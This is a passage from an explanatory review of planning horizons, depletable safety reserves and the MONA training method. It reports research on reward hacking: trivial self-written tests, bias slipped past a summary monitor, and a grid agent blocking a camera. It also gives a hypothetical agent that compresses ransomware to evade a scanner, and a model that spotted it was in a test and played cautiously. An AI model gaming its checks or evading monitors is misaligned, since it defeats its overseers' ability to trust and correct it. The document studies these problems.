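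Even this result is weak. Two of the four escapes still began the career at full effort, and counted as escapes only because effort later fell in an unusual way. The other two used the same random seeds as the two runs that had escaped without help. Something in the training kept moving the program towards high effort even when it started elsewhere, so the first update can't be the whole cause.

### The basketball career

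Maass and Janzen repeated the experiments with a basketball player whose career could last 20 seasons. His main job is to play close to the basket, and his team releases him if he spends less than 12% of his time doing this over three seasons.

The standard learner's careers ended at age 22.6 on average, and practice on longer simulated careers again shortened them, to 21.2. With the division of time fixed, all ten training runs reached the final age of 38. Only four of them followed the pattern of full effort and decline, and these ended with the meniscus at 0.61, compared with 0.76 for dynamic programming. Three others ended at about 0.85.

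In one exception, programs trained on 15 seasons ended with a slightly healthier meniscus than those trained on 7 or 10. The paper treats this as support for the critical horizon, which it puts between 6 and 14 seasons for basketball. This is weak evidence, because programs trained on 20 seasons, even further beyond the critical horizon, matched those trained on 7 or 10.

The two careers also use the same simulator, with different activities and settings. Agreement between them shows that the results don't depend on one set of numbers, but an error in the simulator would affect both. All the learning experiments used PPO or a close variant, so other methods might behave differently.

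### Why a long-horizon objective is not enough

Maass and Janzen's programs used γ = 1, which gives a reward at 65 the same weight as one at 16. Such an objective determines which policy is best, but a learning method may not find that policy, because it can weigh only rewards it has experienced or predicted.

Suppose a program learns the ten-unit example from training runs that last six steps. Drawing every time earns 18 and takes the reserve from 10 to 4, while holding every time earns 12. The program never sees the system fail, so it learns to draw every time. If someone then runs it for ten steps or more, the system fails at the tenth step. Raising γ can't help, because γ is already 1.

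Longer training runs would expose the program to failure, but not if its own choices end each run early. The standard learner's careers stopped at about 28, so it had almost no experience of an ageing bricklayer. (Chen's Q-learning agent avoided this difficulty because it started each episode at a random level of the reserve.)

Hidden damage also makes learning harder. If the program had no memory and couldn't see the level of the ten-unit reserve, it couldn't tell level 10 from level 4, so it couldn't learn to draw at one and hold at the other, however long it trained.

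Finally, a policy-gradient method improves its policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be much better. Maass and Janzen think this is what happened to the programs that began at full effort. These programs weren't myopic in the strict sense, but they used up the knee much as a myopic rule would. (Designers sometimes train a program to have a short horizon on purpose, as the next section explains.)

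### Language models choosing one step at a time

In a language-model agent, by contrast, a large language model trained on huge amounts of text reads a description of the situation and writes the agent's next action. In the experiments below, the model usually hasn't been trained on the task and doesn't learn from its results, although it may read a record of earlier events.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested whether such agents choose badly because they judge each action by how good it looks at the time. Most of their tasks used a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which one link might connect a film to its director and another might connect the director to a birthplace. The agent had to answer a question by following several links in the right order. They made sure that a correct path existed and identified "traps", links that looked best at first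 but led away from good answers.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link. The simplest takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several promising paths open but still ranks them by their scores so far. Lookahead simulates a few further steps before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates many possible paths, usually three steps long, and judges each path's first step by the quality of the whole path. It then takes one step and plans again, which is a form of receding-horizon planning.

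| | Best immediate score | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The first choice mattered most. The differences between methods disappeared when the researchers forced every method to begin with a correct link, and every method failed when forced to begin with a trap.

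On the hardest set of questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with the simplest method to 71.8% with FLARE. In one of the two agent programs tested, the small model Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE answered 73.9% of these questions correctly, while the much larger GPT-4o with the simplest method answered 68.6%. In the other program, their scores were almost equal, at 58.1% and 58.2%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan, and that even one step of lookahead can be enough to avoid this, though only for suitable problems. In the ten-unit example, a reward planner needs five steps.

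The paper concludes that reasoning isn't planning, but it defines reasoning as choosing the action with the best immediate score. This definition excludes models that consider later consequences before answering. In a separate test with household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. The experiments show that early choices based on immediate appeal can ruin a long task, but they don't involve a safety reserve, so they address only part of the problem of gradual depletion.

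### Short-sightedness and failure to coordinate

Several experiments give language models a reserve that they can exhaust, but in most of these experiments a group shares it. The results are harder to interpret because a shared reserve can run out even if everyone is patient.

Suppose a fish is worth 1 today and will grow to be worth 2 next year. A sole owner who doesn't discount the future leaves it in the sea. If four boats will share next year's catch equally, a boat that leaves the fish can expect only 0.5 from it, so even a perfectly patient crew catches it today. The group then gets 1 instead of 2 because its members haven't agreed to wait.

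In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two causes with a simulated energy store. Four copies of the same model each managed one household for 24 rounds, without knowing how long the simulation would last. Each household produced 7.25 units of energy by day and needed 10 at night, so the four together fell 11 units short each round. They could draw on a shared store, contribute to it or reduce their demand.

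The store held up to 60 units, started at 30 and refilled fastest when half full. The researchers varied the refill rate. They told each model to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity, but did not tell it to protect the store. The models couldn't communicate or see one another's past actions.

The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. The last two columns show what the researchers calculated for four selfish households with different discount factors.

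| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, γ = 0.90 | Selfish, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

All three models preserved the store when it could refill as fast as the households needed, and depleted it when it couldn't. At the slowest refill rate, 29 of 30 runs ended with the store almost empty. On average, the store first emptied between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model.

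This happens because the losses start small. If the households drew only the 11 units they were short of, the store would lose less than 2 units in the first round. As the level fell, the store would refill more slowly and lose more each round, until it was empty by the tenth (ignoring wear). The models lasted longer than this, so they must have shown some restraint or contributed something, but not enough. Over 93% of the energy they had to buy from outside was bought in the second half of the simulation.

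In the calculation, selfish households with γ = 0.95 preserve the store, while those with γ = 0.90 deplete it about as much as Grok did. So self-interest alone didn't make depletion unavoidable. Grok's behaviour suggests short-sightedness, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that planning poorly, misunderstanding how the store refills or failing to coordinate could also produce the same pattern. A patient model that expected the others to drain the store might drain it too.

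The calculation also covers only households that follow fixed rules forever, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they need. A clearer test would give one model control of the whole store, but all 180 runs used four models.

At the slowest refill rate, a higher reasoning setting helped only Gemini, reducing its shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's and Grok's shortfalls changed little, ending at 0.463 and 0.581.

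### A fishery with shrinking capacity

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents a reserve that shrinks even if they manage it well. The agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish per round and is permanently eliminated if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings.

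In some runs, the agents could also propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm tested eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families, with five runs each. The table shows how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Fish needed | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
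| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The middle case is the best test of foresight, because the total supply over 12 rounds just matches the agents' needs. They can all survive if they save enough early on, but only 5% of communities managed it.

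In the harshest case, the lake ends up 7 fish short per round, which is exactly what one agent needs. The agents often proposed laws that would expel members, but rarely passed them. Across all three cases, only 1.6% of these proposals passed when a test run showed who would be expelled. The agents failed to agree on a solution that at least one of them had already found, so short-sightedness can't be the only problem.

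Rehm found that letting the models reason at greater length raised success in the harshest case from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful communities survived by reducing their membership. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortage of 7 per round for 14 rounds, raised success by the same amount, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised success only to 15%, which could be chance.

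The treasury result shows how a larger reserve can remove a conflict the agents couldn't resolve. But the reserve helped only if they passed a law to share it out, and most communities still failed.

### A private reserve that agents let run out

In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), each agent appears to share a stock of materials with three others but in effect has its own reserve. The reserve starts at 50 units. In each of eight periods, the agent requests between 0 and 36 units, adds them to its reserve and uses 20 to keep running. If the reserve reaches zero, the agent is permanently out.

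The simulation granted every request in full and the shared stock could never collapse, but the agents believed that taking too much could exhaust it. An agent needed an average of just over 13.75 units per period to survive all eight periods. It could request 36 every time and finish with 178 units.

Many agents requested less than this. Of the 60 agents for each model, 22% ran out of reserve with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% with Llama 4 Maverick and 32% with Amazon Nova Pro. The Claude agents that failed requested 13.4 on average. A steady request of 13.4 shrinks the reserve by 6.6 per period, leaving 3.8 after seven periods and nothing after the eighth.

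Checking one step ahead would have prevented this failure, although it looks like a typical failure through small losses. An agent with 3.8 units left could still request 36 and end the period with 19.8. The failures therefore aren't evidence that the models were unable to plan far ahead.

Downes and colleagues suggest that the models followed a familiar story about sharing a scarce resource and neglected their own survival. Restraint would also be reasonable for an agent that believed the warning about the shared stock. Nova's agents increased their requests over time, but often too late, and most failures occurred in periods 5 to 7.

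The models responded to the end of the game. In a version without private reserves, Claude's requests rose by 17.7 units in the last period, as they would under a plan that places no value on leftover stock. With private reserves, they rose by only 6.0 units.

### One agent with its own money

Business simulations come closer to testing a single agent with a private reserve, because the agent's cash can run out and no other agent shares it. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a model runs a company that starts with $1 million, and most models struggle to avoid bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best run with $11.31 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in every run. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

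These failures can't come from a lack of coordination with other owners of the reserve, but they could have causes other than short-sightedness, such as a poor sales forecast or a product that customers don't want.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a model runs an online shop that pays its costs weeks before it can use its revenue. The shop's bank account was overdrawn on at least one morning in 17 of 90 runs. Ten of those runs ended in bankruptcy, which happens after ten overdrawn mornings in a row. Two runs with GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived.

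The simulation doesn't show the model how many mornings in a row the shop has been overdrawn, so part of the danger is hidden, as it was for the bricklayer. But on 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the shop had enough money in a separate wallet to cover the shortfall, and the model only had to transfer it. Large cash reserves helped shops survive but slowed their growth. Companies face the same conflict when they decide how much to pay in dividends.

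*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, is another business simulation. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the model has to pay daily fees and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235, each averaged over six runs. Several current models can therefore run a small business for a simulated year and increase their starting money many times over. But the averages don't show how close the models came to running out of money in individual runs, and a high average could include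 some failed runs.

A more recent result shows that a low score can also come from caution. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. According to Andon Labs, the model recognised that it was in a test and remembered details from a paper about it. It suspected that suppliers and customers were part of a set-up, and it placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices.

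## When is a short horizon the better choice?

A short horizon works as well as a long one when the most rewarding action now also leaves the best prospects for later. It can work better when the planner's predictions are unreliable. Some AI researchers also propose short horizons as a safety measure, because an agent that ignores the distant future has no reason to carry out a long plan that its designers never intended.

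### When looking ahead changes nothing

A myopic rule is exactly optimal if, in every state, the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the highest continuation value.

The simplest case is when actions don't affect the next state. Someone who fully charges their phone every night can use it heavily today without having less battery tomorrow.

A shop can meet the condition even though its stock carries over from day to day. Suppose it values each unsold tin at what that tin saves on the next order, and on that basis makes the most profit on a single day by starting with 50 tins. As long as it never has more than 50 left over, it can order enough to start every day with 50, so the best plan for one day is the best plan for every day. But if demand falls and the best starting stock drops to 20, the shop may already have 40 tins left, in which case yesterday's order was too large.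 The operations researchers Arthur Veinott and Matthew Sobel worked out conditions of this kind, Veinott for inventories and Sobel for Markov decision processes more generally.

A depletable reserve violates the condition because the action with the largest immediate reward leaves less for later. In the ten-unit example, this happens at every level from 4 to 10, but it usually does little harm. With γ = 0.95, drawing at level 5 gains 1 unit now and reduces later rewards by 0.95, so drawing is still right. At level 4, it gains 1 unit but reduces later rewards by almost 30. The myopic rule therefore chooses the best action at nine of the ten levels, but it also draws at level 4, which destroys the system.

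Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, measure how much actions matter with "action variation", the largest difference that a choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. When actions have no influence, action variation is 0 and a myopic agent loses nothing, as on a website where today's recommendations don't affect how people respond to later ones. The ten-unit example reaches the maximum of 2, because drawing and holding at level 4 lead to different levels with certainty. Lefebvre and Durand also point out that a handful of states can be enough to make a high discount factor necessary, and in the ten-unit example a single state does so.

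### When the model is wrong

Long plans rely on predictions, and their errors build up. If a model overstates the yearly growth factor of a fish stock by 1%, its forecast is 1% too high after one year, 10% too high after ten years and 64% too high after fifty.

Limited data causes a related problem. A planner that estimates the effects of its actions from a few trials will overrate some actions by chance. Because it picks the action with the highest estimated total, it tends to pick an overrated one. A shorter horizon or a lower discount factor gives less weight to the uncertain later part of each estimate.

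The idea that the best horizon depends on the accuracy of the model was the subject of a 2015 paper by Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis. Lefebvre and Durand develop it by splitting the loss from planning into two parts:

loss ≤ loss from undervaluing the future + loss from errors in the model

The loss from undervaluing the future is zero once γ reaches Denis's threshold γ*, above which the best policy no longer changes. The loss from model errors shrinks as the planner collects more data. With little data, a γ below γ* can therefore give a better policy if it reduces the loss from model errors by more than it increases the loss from undervaluing the future. The paper's bounds on these losses depend on properties of the true system that the planner doesn't know, so they can guide the choice of γ but can't determine it.

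Lefebvre and Durand argue that a short horizon is also more attractive when the agent can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. The threshold γ* tended to fall as they merged more states. When the agent couldn't distinguish any states, a myopic agent did as well as any other.

This result needs care when the hidden quantity is a safety reserve, because the comparison is made inside a simplified model that treats all the merged states as equally likely, whatever the agent has done before. If the ten-unit example hid its level in this way, drawing would give a higher reward than holding in the simplified model and lead to the same state, so it would look best at every discount factor. But in the real system at γ = 0.95, always drawing is worth much less than always holding.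 The short horizon loses nothing in the simplified model only because that model leaves out the depletion.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of noise in the agent's sensors. Without noise, the highest discount factor earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some lower discount factors did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. But a badly balanced pole falls within moments, so the test offers little guidance about a reserve that takes years to run out.

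### When a longer safety check causes more accidents

Model errors can also make a safety check worse as it looks further ahead. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) tested this in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* with SPICE, a program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to block unsafe actions during training.

At each step, the learning agent proposes an action. SPICE makes a linear approximation of its model around the current state, with an allowance for error. It then works backwards from the requirement that every state within the horizon be safe, to find the action sequences that would meet that requirement even with the worst errors allowed. It picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal and carries out that action.

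The paper illustrates the calculation with a car that has a speed of 0.9 and a speed limit of 1. At each step, an acceleration of a adds 0.1 × a to the speed, and an unpredictable error raises or lowers it by up to 0.01. If the car can't brake and its acceleration must be between 0 and 1, extending the paper's two-step calculation to other horizons gives these limits.

| Steps checked | Allowance for error by the last step | Highest acceleration permitted now |
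|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.11 | no acceptable plan |

The check becomes stricter with each extra step because it treats every error as pushing the speed up. If the errors were independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, their total after ten steps would have a standard deviation of only about 0.018, so the total near 0.10 that the longer check guards against would be extremely unlikely. At eleven steps, no action passes the check.

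SPICE then hands over to a simple backup controller, which can't always keep the system safe. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the horizon on ten simulated control tasks. A one-step horizon usually gave poor safety because the system easily reached states with no safe action. In a task with an obstacle, violations kept falling as the horizon grew. In several others, including adaptive cruise control and driving an underpowered car up a hill, very long horizons led to more violations than moderate ones. The researchers used five steps for all tasks, although choosing a horizon for each task would have worked better.

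They also compared five-step SPICE with CPO and with a method that uses a neural network to estimate the long-term safety of each action. The table shows violations during training for six of the tasks.

| Task | CPO | Learned long-term estimate | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving up a hill | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
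| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Second obstacle task | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |

On average, the method with the learned estimate had 3.8 times as many violations as SPICE. Nearly all of SPICE's advantage comes from the first two tasks in the table. Across the other six tasks in which violations occurred, the ratio is only about 1.1. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE may have done worse on the last three tasks because its linear approximation was too crude, or because the violations had causes more than five steps earlier, which the learned estimate could detect but SPICE couldn't.

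A short horizon works better only if prediction errors grow faster than the danger does. If failure lies beyond the short horizon, the remedy is a better model or a limit calculated in advance.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a short horizon as a safety feature rather than as a way to cope with ignorance. The proposal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem-solving. Holtman's agent runs indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead.

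An agent that plans only N steps ahead never develops new capabilities that take more than N steps to produce a net benefit, so its supervisors have fewer hidden purposes to look for. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future also have no immediate effect. Holtman adds that if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

The same features can endanger a safety reserve, because an agent that ignores wrong instructions about the distant future will also ignore correct ones. In the ten-unit example, Holtman's agent would use up the reserve if N were 4 or less.

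### How MONA works

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method intended to keep the safety benefit of a short horizon without making the agent behave short-sightedly (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, when the hack takes several steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit its absence.

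Training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives an immediate reward, r_I.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens. This judgement becomes a second reward, the approval r_A.
3. The training program adjusts the agent to choose actions with a higher r_I + r_A. Rewards from later steps have no influence on how it adjusts the current action.

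Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA removes that link, so an early action gets no extra reward for setting up a later hack.

The overseer's approval replaces the continuation value in the Bellman equation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the two are equal, the agent learns the best policy, and that if the approval is the value of carrying on as a human expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

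### The three test environments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems by writing ten test cases and then writing code. It earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. After about 500 training steps, it answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with a list already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on those separate tests. The result held across ten training runs for each method.

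The second test used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only its summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

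Ordinary training pushed the average score above 0.4. The model never named a nationality, and the monitor that read its summaries penalised almost nothing. But the model had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

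In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which meant the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, so the benefit in this test came from the short horizon rather than from the monitor.

The third test allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so the intended result was one box. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

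Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. The one-step agent often failed to complete the task, but agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without hacking. When the hack needed more boxes, and so more steps, longer horizons remained safe.

These tests show that the method can work, but the researchers designed each environment to contain a particular hack. The two tests with language models had only two steps. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in auctions. Under ordinary training, they never settled on the collusion that the researchers expected, so MONA had no hack to prevent.

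### What the method gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always get less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, since it doesn't try to maximise the total. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, but some might have come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it.

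For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough. They intended it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

MONA also does not prevent some hacks. In the programming test, a model could still write code that looked up the expected answer to each test, because that takes only one step. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. And a model may pursue long-term aims it acquired in some other way, since MONA removes only the incentive that this stage of training would add.

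### When a slightly longer horizon does worse

Letting an agent optimise over a few steps instead of one usually improves its performance, but can also reduce it. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent chooses between two paths of three steps each. With a one-step horizon it takes the path worth 91 in total, and with a two-step horizon it takes the path worth −91.

The following rewards would produce those totals.

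| | Step 1 | Total after 2 steps | Total after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path (1, −10, 100) | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path (−1, 10, −100) | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent chooses correctly by luck. The two-step agent's horizon includes the gain on the lower path but not the loss that follows it. A three-step agent's horizon would include both, so it would choose the upper path.

A reserve can cause the same reversal if the reward for spending it is delayed. Suppose that drawing at level 4 of the ten-unit example gave no immediate reward and a reward of 5 on the next step. A one-step planner would hold, because holding gives 2 immediately, and the system would survive. A two-step planner would draw and cross the point of no return. A planner with a longer horizon would hold only if that horizon included the failure.

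### What happens to a reserve under an overseer?

Under MONA, the agent protects a reserve only to the extent that the overseer recognises the depletion and gives lower approval to actions that cause it. In the ten-unit example with γ = 0.9, an agent at level 4 compares 3 plus the approval for dropping to level 3 with 2 plus the approval for staying at level 4.

| What the overseer believes | Approval for drawing | Approval for holding | Agent's choice |
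|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 is the lowest safe level | 7.3 | 18 | hold |
| Level 3 is still safe | 18 | 18.9 | draw |
| Nothing, because the level is hidden | same for both | same for both | draw |
| The agent will always draw afterwards | 7.3 | 9.3 | hold |

An overseer who knows the limit doesn't have to value holding precisely. The agent would still hold even if he undervalued it by 9 units. But an overseer who puts the limit one level too low approves the fatal draw, and no later reward or loss will correct the agent.

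The last row shows that an overseer can protect the reserve even if he would have used it up himself. If he expects constant drawing and correctly foresees the failure, his approval makes the agent hold at every level from 10 down to 4. The agent then earns a total of 20, more than the 19.5 from always drawing, as the theorem about human experts guarantees. The best policy, which uses up the buffer first, earns 24.7.

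Letting the overseer see what happens before he gives his approval can bring back the hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and using the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy.

This is a problem for reserves with a hidden threshold. If approval depended on the consequences, the overseer would find out where the threshold is, but the incentive for multi-step hacks would return. He can still learn about the threshold from other sources, such as research or earlier failures of similar systems. For gradual damage, he also needs a running total, because if he sees only one hour of kneeling at a time, he has no more reason to reject the ten-thousandth hour than the first.

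### The case for accepting the risk

Defenders of short horizons can reply that depleting a reserve is a known danger, so people can measure the reserve, set a limit and tell the overseer about it. People can't take these precautions against a harmful strategy that nobody has thought of, but a short horizon still removes the incentive for it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner that checks outgoing code might catch the ransomware. But if ordinary training penalises the agent whenever that happens, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never considered the possibility.

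Adjusting the horizon can't always prevent both exhausting the reserve and hacking. The horizon must be longer than the delay before failure to protect the reserve, but shorter than the number of steps a hack takes to prevent the hack. In the ten-unit example, a reward planner needs a five-step horizon to protect the reserve. If the agent could also cheat with a three-step plan, every horizon would leave at least one of the two problems.

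A separate limit on the reserve, such as the limit of 4 in the ten-unit example, avoids this conflict. It moves the need for foresight from the agent to whoever sets the limit.
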